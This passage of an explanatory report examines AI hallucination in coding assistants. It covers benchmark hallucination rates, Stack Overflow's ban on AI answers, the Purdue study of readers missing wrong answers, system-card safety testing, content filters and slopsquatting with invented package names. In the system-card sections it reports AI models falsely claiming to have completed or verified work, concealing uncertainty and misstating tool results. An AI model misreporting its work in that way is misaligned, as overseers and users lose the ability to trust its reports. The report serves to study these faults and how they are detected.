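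The largest change in OpenAI's models came in September. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, so it almost never abstained when it lacked the answer. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, and its accuracy was 4 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At a fixed accuracy of 60%, that drop in the hallucination rate would cut wrong answers from about 37 to about 20 per 100 questions.

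Google's change looks larger still, but the two figures come from different versions of the test. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on version 1, and Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on version 1.1. For the new version, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. The different questions probably account for some of the 84-point gap between the Gemini models, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy is about 48%, below Gemini 3 Pro's 54%, but its question set was harder, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether its caution led it to give fewer correct answers.

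The results don't show how either company did it, and Artificial Analysis gives no cause for the fall at OpenAI. Google has publicly described some of its work on hallucination. In *Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud*, Morange (2026) interviews Cyrus Rashtchian, whose team built a system that repeatedly searches a company's databases and then prompts the model to check its own findings. Repeated searching can't explain a better score on AA-Omniscience, because models take the test without tools. Self-checking could, but the interview doesn't connect it with Gemini 4.

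Two other explanations seem plausible. Developers may have started to reward abstention in training. They now have a commercial reason to do so, because in January 2026 Artificial Analysis added the test to its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the score and the hallucination rate for 5%. The newer models may also be better at following the instruction to admit ignorance. If so, some of the improvement would disappear in a product whose system prompt lacks that instruction. How often GPT-5-mini abstained on SimpleQA also depended on its instructions.

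### When the model can search

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge to search well, so a test of memory is relevant even to coding assistants, most of which can search documentation. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP. A model familiar with the term will search for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, while one that isn't may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. A model also has to recognise a gap in its knowledge before it will look something up, which is why Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with modest knowledge may suit products with good search tools.

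*HalluHard*, a benchmark from early 2026, is closer than AA-Omniscience to the way people use a deployed assistant. Its 950 questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding each open a conversation of several turns. Models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves the sources to check whether they support those claims. The best configuration in the original experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This is a share of all the output the judge assessed, including the correct part, so it can't be compared with a rate from AA-Omniscience. Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and current ones may do better, but the result shows that a model can still hallucinate often when it has a search tool.

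### Choosing a model by the cost of an error

The choice between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention or partial answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses k points, Fable scores 79 − 12k and Argon scores 48 − 2k. The scores are equal when k is 3.1, so Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Argon is better if it does more.

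Errors do little harm when an assistant helps people write throwaway scripts. The user runs the script at once, so an invented function soon produces an error message, and the user asks again. A penalty of half a point per error might be enough. When an assistant tells a bank's engineers which commands to run on a live payments database, a wrong option could delete records or halt payments, and a penalty of 10 points may well be too low.

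| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (throwaway scripts) | 73 | 47 |
| 1 (the benchmark's own penalty) | 67 | 46 |
| 3.1 (break-even) | 42 | 42 |
| 10 (live payments database) | −41 | 28 |

Fable is clearly better for the scripts, but for the payments database it is worse than having no assistant. Argon is still useful there, even though it leaves about half the questions unanswered.

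However, abstentions sometimes deserve a penalty too. If the bank's engineers have to ask a colleague each time the assistant declines to answer, and the bank deducts half a point for this, the break-even penalty for an error rises from 3.1 to about 5. Argon would still be the better choice for the database, but a company that set the error penalty at 4 would now prefer Fable.

The deployer should also compare settings of the same model. At high effort, Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64, which works out to about one more wrong answer per 100 questions than at maximum effort. Many deployers could accept that for a faster or cheaper reply.

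These calculations apply only roughly to a real product. The questions are deliberately difficult, so both models should make fewer errors on everyday requests, and the difference between them may shrink. The questions are also all in English and have short answers, whereas a coding assistant writes whole files. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to help write the questions may have favoured OpenAI's models.

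A deployer can get better figures by collecting a few hundred questions from its own users, working out the right answers, and running each candidate model on them with the product's system prompt and tools. It should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If the models differed as much as they do on the benchmark, 200 questions would produce about 24 wrong answers from one and 4 from the other, which is enough to tell them apart. Two models with error rates of 2% and 3% would produce about 4 and 6, a gap that could easily be chance.

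## Stack Overflow's ban and the wrong answers readers accept

Some wrong answers will reach people whichever model a deployer chooses, and those people have to notice them. In December 2022, moderators at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because checking them had overwhelmed the site's volunteers. Researchers at Purdue University later found that readers missed about four in ten of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Models have improved much since then, but most software teams still rely on a person to read what the assistant wrote.

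### The ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days people were pasting Stack Overflow questions into it and posting thousands of its replies, many without the expertise or patience to check them. On 5 December the moderators who had been on the site that weekend banned the practice. They explained in their notice that the answers were often wrong, typically looked as if they might be good, and were very easy to produce. Finding the errors often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject well.

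Stack Overflow already had plenty of wrong answers from people, and it had votes, comments and moderators to deal with them. But as one user pointed out in the discussion under the notice, bad human answers are fairly easy to recognise, because they tend to be badly written or to lack an explanation. The same user had seen members who had previously written only a few answers post more than 50 in less than a day. Another user wrote that an answer takes a few seconds to generate, but each person needs minutes to read, understand and test it.

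The moderators called the ban temporary because they didn't think a few of them had the right to impose a permanent one. It is still in force. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), dated 29 July 2026, bans the use of generative AI in everything users post except their own profiles, including to reword an answer. Moderators can penalise a user they believe has broken the rule even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable. This is harsh on someone who posts a correct answer, but the volunteers couldn't keep up with judging every post on its merits.

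Enforcement has been contentious. At one point the company that runs the site told moderators that they could not act on a post merely because it looked machine-written or because a detection tool had flagged it, according to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026), which examines how contributors reacted to the company's AI projects, mentions a moderator strike. A gentler measure had some effect. Stack Exchange's *February 22, 2024 Update* (2024) describes an experiment in which a banner reminding users of the ban reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-generated, with no significant change in how often people answered. (Some users may just have disguised their posts better.)

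Stack Overflow (2025) announced on 2 December 2025 that AI Assist, an AI chat tool, had become part of the site. Visitors can therefore read AI answers there but can't post them. The two policies are fairly consistent, since someone who opens a chat tool knows that the answer comes from AI, whereas a posted answer appears under a person's name.

Far fewer people now ask questions on Stack Overflow. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 109,120 new questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. The monthly total had already halved between 2014 and ChatGPT's release, so AI can't account for the whole decline. But many of the missing questions presumably go to coding assistants, where nobody else votes on the answer before the user acts on it.

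### The Purdue study

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), presented at the CHI conference in 2024, measured how often ChatGPT's programming answers were wrong. The researchers sampled 517 Stack Overflow questions, balanced by popularity, age and type (conceptual, how-to or debugging). They pasted each question into a fresh session of the free ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first answer.

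Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials. At first they often disagreed, scoring 0.45 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. They revised their definitions until the score reached 0.83, then divided the remaining answers between them.

Of the answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose, meaning they included repetition, irrelevant material or more information than the reader needed. An answer counted as incorrect if it had even one false sentence, so the 52% includes answers that were mostly right.

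The most common fault, found in 54% of the incorrect answers, was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, so much of the 52% isn't hallucination either. When asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++, for example, it explained the benefits of encapsulation. Factual errors, such as invented links or false claims about what an interface does, appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers, and faulty code in 28%. An answer could have several faults. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong or non-existent library functions, and only 2% were syntax errors.

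ChatGPT got 58% of the obscure questions wrong and 45% of the popular ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models do worst on facts that are rare in their training data, although the obscure questions may also have been harder.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 12 people by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. Each had 20 minutes to work through up to eight of the questions. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer, in the same format and in random order. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. Participants rated both answers for correctness and quality, chose the one they preferred, and guessed which was ChatGPT's. They could search the web and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

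Participants each rated answers to about five questions, which produced 56 pairs of ratings. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. They correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so knowing that a machine wrote an answer evidently doesn't protect readers from its mistakes.

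### Why the wrong answers persuaded people

Participants had the most trouble with errors that they could check only by running code in a development environment or reading long documentation. They often missed these errors or underestimated how wrong the answer was. Kabir and colleagues don't give separate detection rates for invented functions, faulty logic and misunderstood questions.

Seven of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because its explanations seemed logical and insightful, and because it was thorough and easy to read. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Six blamed their lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

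The wording of answers to another 2,000 questions helps explain the effect of tone. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than people did and 83% fewer fillers, such as "I mean", but no more words of certainty, such as "always". The confident impression therefore seems to come mainly from a lack of expressed doubt. People on Stack Overflow also warned more often about a solution's side effects. A reader who treats "I guess" as a reason to check an answer gets no such signal from ChatGPT, whether its answer is right or wrong.

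Thoroughness misleads readers in a similar way. A full explanation with sample code is some evidence that a human writer understands the problem, because producing it takes effort and knowledge, but a language model can produce an equally full explanation of a function that doesn't exist.

The 39% figure is very uncertain. Participants made about 35 judgements of wrong answers, if they reached the eight questions equally often. Even if every judgement were independent, a sample that small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 55%. The questions also came from a single site, and nearly all the participants were students. They knew they were looking for errors and had a human answer for comparison, which someone using a coding assistant usually lacks. On the other hand, they had no project of their own to run the code in, which is how working programmers discover many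 errors.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The researchers also gave GPT-4, then new, 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it got 15 wrong. Later error rates vary with the task. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) found hallucinations in 58% of models' answers to questions about code, but it had only 15 questions and the models are no longer current. *Between the Commits* (2026) followed the development of one program written entirely by Claude and found at least one inaccuracy in roughly one of every four or five responses. Claude was 94% accurate when reporting or verifying facts, but only 79% accurate when proposing design fixes.

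### How much AI code people review

Researchers have since learned more about how far developers trust AI code than about how many of its errors they catch. Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, cited in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, found that 46% of developers distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-verification software. In that survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's history.

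A later survey gives a higher figure for human review, but it is compatible with Sonar's result. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it into the shared program. The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the work. Sonar asked whether individuals always check their own code before committing it, whereas the LeadDev figure covers review before merging, and "most or all" is a looser standard than "always". Both sponsors have an interest in showing that human review falls short.

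The LeadDev survey is more informative about the quality of review. In it, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Neither kind of review would reliably catch an outdated library version or a rare case the code handles wrongly.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported such bugs less often (correlation −0.53). Careful reading may help, but people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer of their mistakes.

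Some developers record their doubts in code comments. *TODO* (2026), a study of such comments, quotes a developer who kept a function that Copilot had suggested and admitted, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". (A regex is a pattern for searching text.) Anyone who reads that code later will see the warning, but a developer who mistakenly believes the code is sound won't leave one.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reports a large experiment that comes closer to measuring detection. Researchers planted small bugs in the code that an AI assistant gave to 917 students, and about 90% of the 2,636 sessions ended in success. So people can usually arrive at working code even when the assistant makes mistakes. But the success rate doesn't measure how often students noticed the bugs, and course exercises have a definite right result, which many requests at work don't.

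### What helps a reviewer

Deployers who add explanations to an AI's answers can make the wrong ones more convincing. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI's recommendation and had them decide whether to accept each change. Participants saw the recommendation alone, with review comments, or with both comments and notes in the code that pointed to the lines behind the decision. They trusted the system most, at 3.99 out of 5, when it gave both comments and notes, but followed its advice most often, 89% of the time, when it gave comments without the notes.

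Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have prompted people to question the advice, which would be good. But following a wrong recommendation raises the agreement figure as much as following a right one, so a deployer can't tell from these results which display led to better decisions. Earlier experiments with AI decision aids, cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), found that explanations can increase reliance whether or not the AI is right.

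Kabir and colleagues wanted each answer to indicate how uncertain it was, in place of ChatGPT's general warning that it may be inaccurate. Whether this helps seems to depend on what the indicator is based on. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* notes that marking likely errors can draw programmers' attention to them, but that in one study highlighting tokens by the probability the model had given them did not change behaviour.

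A plausible reason for the difference is that a model choosing between `count` and `total` as a variable name may give each a modest probability, although both would work, while an invented function with a conventional name can get a high one. Highlighting the improbable tokens would then draw the reader's attention to the variable name instead of the invented function.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and its users check only the 25 that it marks as uncertain. If 15 of the wrong answers are marked, users miss 5 errors. If the marks are no better than chance, only about 5 of the wrong answers are marked and users miss the other 15. Users may also assume that unmarked answers are correct, in which case a poor mark is worse than none. A deployer should therefore test whether marked answers are wrong more often than unmarked ones before showing the marks to users. The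 same applies to an assistant that expresses doubt in words, such as "I'm not certain this option exists".

A more promising instruction is to think about the problem before seeing the AI's answer. In experiments with decision aids, this reduced over-reliance but took more effort. A reviewer could write down what a function should return for two or three inputs before opening the assistant's version, and would then have something besides the assistant's explanation to check the code against. Nobody seems to have shown that the benefit carries over to professional code review, and busy reviewers may well skip the step.

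Reviewers say they would be stricter with code labelled as AI-written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked reviewers what they would do if they still had doubts about a change before approving it. For human-written changes, 19% would block the change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 44% for AI-written ones. The share who would approve the change and note the doubt fell from 20% to 6%. Such a label is easy to add, but it can't help with an error that raises no doubt.

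Participants in the Purdue study asked for links to official documentation and a way to run the code inside the answer. Both would shorten the checks people found hardest. Readers would still have to check each link, since a model can invent one or cite a page that doesn't support the claim.

Over-reliance remains the hardest problem for developers themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed often worried that relying on AI would make review shallower. Developers offered helpful strategies for the study's other severe problems, such as imprecise or badly presented AI comments, but none for this one.

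### The cost of human review

The Purdue researchers spent about 216 hours labelling 517 answers, or 25 minutes per answer. That time included working out definitions and judging style as well as correctness, so a reviewer looking only for errors would be faster. Participants in the user study spent about four minutes on each question, including reading both answers and filling in the rating forms, and missed 39% of the wrong answers. At 25 minutes per answer, a company whose assistant gives 1,000 answers a day would need more than 400 hours a day to check them all.

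In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review had become slower since they adopted AI, according to 38%, while 25% said it had become faster. Some 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote.

Adding another human reviewer helps less than one might expect. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and one reader misses 39% of them, about 8 get through. A second reader with the same miss rate would reduce that to about 3, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would probably overlap, because an explanation fluent enough to convince one reader is likely to convince the next.

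Human review therefore works best on the few changes where an error would do serious harm. Kerner quotes CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, who would send changes to payment logic, authorisation rules, database structures and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. Gill's company sells the alternative to human review, but his advice seems sound, provided automatic tests cover the rest. Most teams aren't ready to follow it, since 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

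A deployer can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in a sample of changes, as the student experiment did, and removing any they miss before merging the code. If the reviewers catch 25 of 40 planted errors and find 50 genuine ones in the same period, there were probably about 80 genuine errors, of which 30 got through. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the assistant's own, such as a missing bracket instead of a plausible option that doesn't exist, the reviewers will look better than they are.

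## How OpenAI's system cards separate offensive content from false claims

An automatic filter can check every answer, which human reviewers can't, but a filter built to catch abusive language won't detect an invented function. OpenAI treats offensive output and false output as separate risks when it tests its models, and it reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. In the cards for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), it judges offensive content against a written policy and measures hallucination by counting factual errors in conversations that users had flagged.

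### Scoring content against a policy

OpenAI calls output that its policies forbid "disallowed content". Some of it is offensive, such as hate and gore, and some is dangerous, such as help with a violent crime. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. The score is the share of the model's replies that don't break the relevant policy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), other language models grade the replies.

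| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8% | 97.3% |

OpenAI concludes that the GPT-5.6 models perform much like their predecessors, except on gore. The two smaller models did even worse on gore, at 60.0% and 58.5%. For GPT-6 Astra, the score also covers actions the model takes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety evaluations and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

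OpenAI measured these percentages on cases that its existing models handled badly, and without the extra safeguards in its products, so they don't describe ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in reply to 5.7% of the difficult prompts but in 0.039% of ordinary ChatGPT replies, a rate about 150 times lower.

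The difficult prompts are also a poor guide to trends. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on the difficult prompts moved in the right direction in only seven of those cases. In three others, all concerning extremism, the scores didn't change.

### Checking factual claims

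A grader needs information about the world as well as the conversation to judge a factual claim. OpenAI describes its grading method most fully in the GPT-5 system card. A language model with web access checked answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use for major and minor factual errors. To test this grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

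In OpenAI's results, 4.5% of the factual claims that gpt-5-thinking made were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Since gpt-5-thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, it made roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses, most of them presumably minor. The 4.5% rate can therefore sound more reassuring to a deployer than it should, because it is a share of claims, not responses.

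OpenAI also used two public sets of questions that ask for biographies or detailed explanations. For these, o3 listed the relevant claims in each response, checked them in groups of ten with a web browser, and marked each one true, false or unsure. This method should work well for a date of birth, but it is less suited to a claim about what a command does in a particular release of a tool, because checking that may require running the command.

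The 2026 cards instead use anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model's reply contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat flagged ones. The gains were largest at settings where the model answers quickly, with little reasoning.

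A model can make fewer factual errors without getting better at avoiding disallowed content. Later in September, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI reported that both made substantially fewer factual errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts but did about as well on disallowed content.

OpenAI warns that error rates in the flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The set is also biased towards errors that users notice, because it contains only conversations in which a user reported one. Readers miss many errors, as the Purdue study found, and a question that produces only unnoticed errors would never enter the set. The selection also favours new models, because every conversation in it contains an older model's error. A new model with the same overall accuracy would make different mistakes, so it would repeat fewer of the flagged ones.

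OpenAI's system cards cover models' false reports about their own work under alignment, so a deployer who reads only the hallucination section would miss them. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they might elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

### How often each fault occurs

Williams and colleagues counted both offensive content and false claims in the same sample of about 700,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The table shows some of their categories.

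| Fault | Replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322 |
| False claims to have completed a task | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 247 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 207 |
| Sexual content | 110 |
| Harassment | 63 |
| Hate | 39 |
| Graphic violence | 14 |

The 11 categories of disallowed content add up to about 312 per 100,000, slightly fewer than fabricated facts alone. The first four rows add up to about 1,035, although one reply can count in several categories.

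OpenAI counts a reply as containing a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. The figure therefore leaves out unintentional errors, such as an invented function with no sign of doubt in the reasoning, so the real gap between false and offensive output is probably larger. But OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for this category has relatively low precision, so some of the 322 are likely to be false alarms.

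The sample also excludes conversations with attached files and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, companies' own products and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it misses much technical work. OpenAI's figures for coding inside the company come from a simulation in which a new model continues a recorded session from some point while another model imitates the responses of its tools. OpenAI reports that in 50,319 such tasks, a monitor raised a low-severity flag on 14.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover ignored instructions as well as concealed uncertainty and deception, so they show only roughly how common false claims are.

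OpenAI gives no matching figure for offensive output in coding work. Such output is presumably rarer there than in general chat, because coding requests, such as fixing a failing test, seldom lead to it.

### Who notices and who is harmed

Readers can usually recognise abuse from the text alone, but they often can't tell that a technical claim is false that way. In one session at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, though its reasoning indicated that it hadn't. The sentence would have read the same if the calculation had been real. It was only after someone challenged the claim that the model found its script had inserted the known answer.

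Automatic graders can have the same difficulty. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had models answer prompts from a public collection of chats and used the answers to predict how often each fault occurs in ChatGPT. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader roughly tripled the error in the predictions for concealed uncertainty, which was the worst case. Across all the kinds of misaligned behaviour they tracked, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, so the visible text is often enough for a rough estimate.

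Noticing a false claim also helps a reader more than noticing offensive content does. A reader who spots a wrong command before running it loses only a few minutes, but they can't recognise an insult until they have read it.

An offensive answer usually harms the reader or the people it insults immediately, and then the deployer's reputation if a screenshot circulates. A false technical claim mostly damages systems and data, and may harm people who have never used the assistant. For example, if a model recommends a library release with a known security flaw, the code may run normally for months before an attacker uses the flaw to steal customers' records. By then, the company may struggle to trace the problem back to the assistant.

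This contrast fits hate and gore better than it fits the rest of OpenAI's disallowed content. Someone who follows instructions for a violent crime can injure people who never saw the conversation, even weeks later.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats the two risks separately. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a guide for organisations that build or use generative AI, lists 12 risks. One is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a system states with confidence. Obscene, degrading or abusive content is a separate risk, and so is dangerous, violent or hateful content.

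### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 0.02% are offensive (2 a day) and 3% contain a false technical claim (300 a day). A filter stops 90% of the offensive answers before anyone sees them. Users and automatic checks catch 80% of the false claims before anyone acts on them. Each offensive answer that gets through costs the deployer $5,000 in complaints and lost business, and each false claim costs $50 in wasted work. For either fault,

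daily cost = answers × rate × (1 − share caught) × cost per miss

Offensive answers therefore cost 10,000 × 0.0002 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $1,000 a day, and false claims cost 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.2 × $50 = $3,000. Each other row in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumptions | Offensive answers | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Better checks catch 95% of false claims | $1,000 | $750 |
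| A public chat service, where each offensive answer costs $50,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| An agent with access to live systems, where each false claim costs $500 | $1,000 | $30,000 |

With the starting figures, false claims are the larger problem unless an offensive answer costs more than $15,000. A company with a public chatbot might well put the cost higher, but a figure that high would be hard to justify for a coding assistant that only a firm's own engineers use.

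Average costs can hide rare disasters. If one in every 10,000 missed false claims destroys data worth $1 million, the average cost per miss rises from $50 to $150, and the daily cost of false claims triples to $9,000. At 60 misses a day, this would happen about once every five and a half months. A three-month trial would probably not include such a disaster, so the deployer might conclude that false claims cost very little.

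### What the commercial filters check

Microsoft and Amazon sell filters for both offensive content and false claims with their platforms for running language models. The better-known kind is a harm classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled, for example as hateful or harmless. It rates each new text in each category, and the software blocks the text if a rating passes a limit the deployer has chosen.

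Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of the content. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. It rates the classifier's confidence that a text belongs in a category, so a mild insult can receive a high rating if it is clearly an insult.

Neither rating measures whether an answer is true. Suppose one answer recommends `CompletableFuture.delayedExecutor`, a method in Java's standard library, and another recommends `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, the invented method from MiniMax-M3's answer. A harm classifier should give both answers the lowest rating in every category, because neither is abusive. A stricter limit would block more text about violence but still let the invented method through.

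Training a classifier on true and false statements instead wouldn't solve the problem. The two method names are equally plausible, so the classifier would have to memorize Java's library, and it would go out of date with the next release.

A groundedness check uses a model to look for statements in an answer that aren't supported by the documents supplied to the answering model. The checking model receives the answer, those documents, and usually the question. Azure's version can point out the unsupported passages. Bedrock's scores the answer separately for how well the documents support it and how relevant it is to the question, and blocks it if either score falls below the deployer's limit.

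Suppose an assistant retrieves a page stating that `--max-idle` sets a tool's waiting time in seconds. The assistant tells the user to type `--max-idle 60` for a one-minute wait, and adds that `--no-idle` turns waiting off. The page supports the first statement but doesn't mention `--no-idle`, so the check should flag the second, even if `--no-idle` is real and appears on another page.

A groundedness check compares an answer with documents, which limits its use in a coding assistant. When the assistant answers from what the model learned in training, there are no documents to compare the answer with. Even when documentation is available, it describes the functions that a new program calls but rarely the program itself.

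### Context, defamation and false alarms

Whether an answer is offensive also depends on context, so a grader can't always tell from the answer alone. A moderator building a word filter may need a list of slurs, and a programmer who asks how to kill orphaned child processes is asking about software. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent but typically no single message does. It also tried a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In cases like these, a grader needs to see more of what the user has written, whereas checking whether a function exists requires access to the library.

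Some false claims are also attacks on a person. An assistant investigating a security breach might report, in neutral language, that a named engineer planted a back door, when the engineer only approved a routine update. That claim could severely damage the engineer's reputation. A harm classifier would probably pass it because it contains no abuse, but a groundedness check with access to the project's change history could catch it. An assistant that writes about identifiable people needs both kinds of check, and a person should read any accusation before it goes further.

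Both kinds of filter also block good answers. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's models with requests about biology. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

False alarms matter most when the fault is rare. If the harm classifier in the invented example wrongly blocked 0.5% of acceptable answers, it would stop about 50 good answers a day to catch fewer than two offensive ones. If a groundedness check caught 80% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers, it would flag 240 false answers and 485 good ones. The groundedness check would raise fewer false alarms for each fault it caught, but it would affect far more good answers in total.

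A deployer could reasonably block the 50, but blocking the 485 would make the assistant noticeably less useful. It could instead show the flagged answers with the unsupported sentences marked. About a third of the marked answers would contain a false claim, compared with fewer than 1% of the unmarked ones, so users would have good reason to check the marked answers.

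## Software packages that do not exist

An invented software package is one of the easiest hallucinations to detect, because a program can look up the name in the package registry, but it is also one of the more dangerous. In 2024, researchers found that at least 5% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, and a replication in 2026 found much the same. If an attacker registers one of those names, the lookup will succeed, and users who follow the assistant's advice will install the attacker's code. Deployers therefore need more checks than the lookup.

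### How an invented name becomes a security risk

When a programmer types `pip install` and a name, the package manager pip downloads the package with that name from PyPI, Python's public registry, and installs it along with any packages it depends on. JavaScript's npm works similarly. A package's code can run during installation, and it runs when a program imports the package. That code usually has the same access to files and passwords as the person or coding agent that ran it.

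Anyone can publish a package under a name that nobody has taken. *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of package managers' settings, explains that a new upload to PyPI or npm becomes installable worldwide within seconds. Fedora and other Linux distributions have people review changes first. Such review would be difficult for PyPI, where users create 700 to 800 new projects a day (PyPI, 2026).

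If nobody has registered an invented package name, the install fails. Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a name that models tend to invent and publishing malicious code under it. When someone later asks an assistant a similar question and gets the same name, the install succeeds and they get the malicious package. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victims or tamper with the model.

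Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that a campaign published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, using plausible names like those that models invent. The packages ran their code as soon as a program imported them, then installed software that steals data and gives an attacker remote access.

### The 2024 baseline

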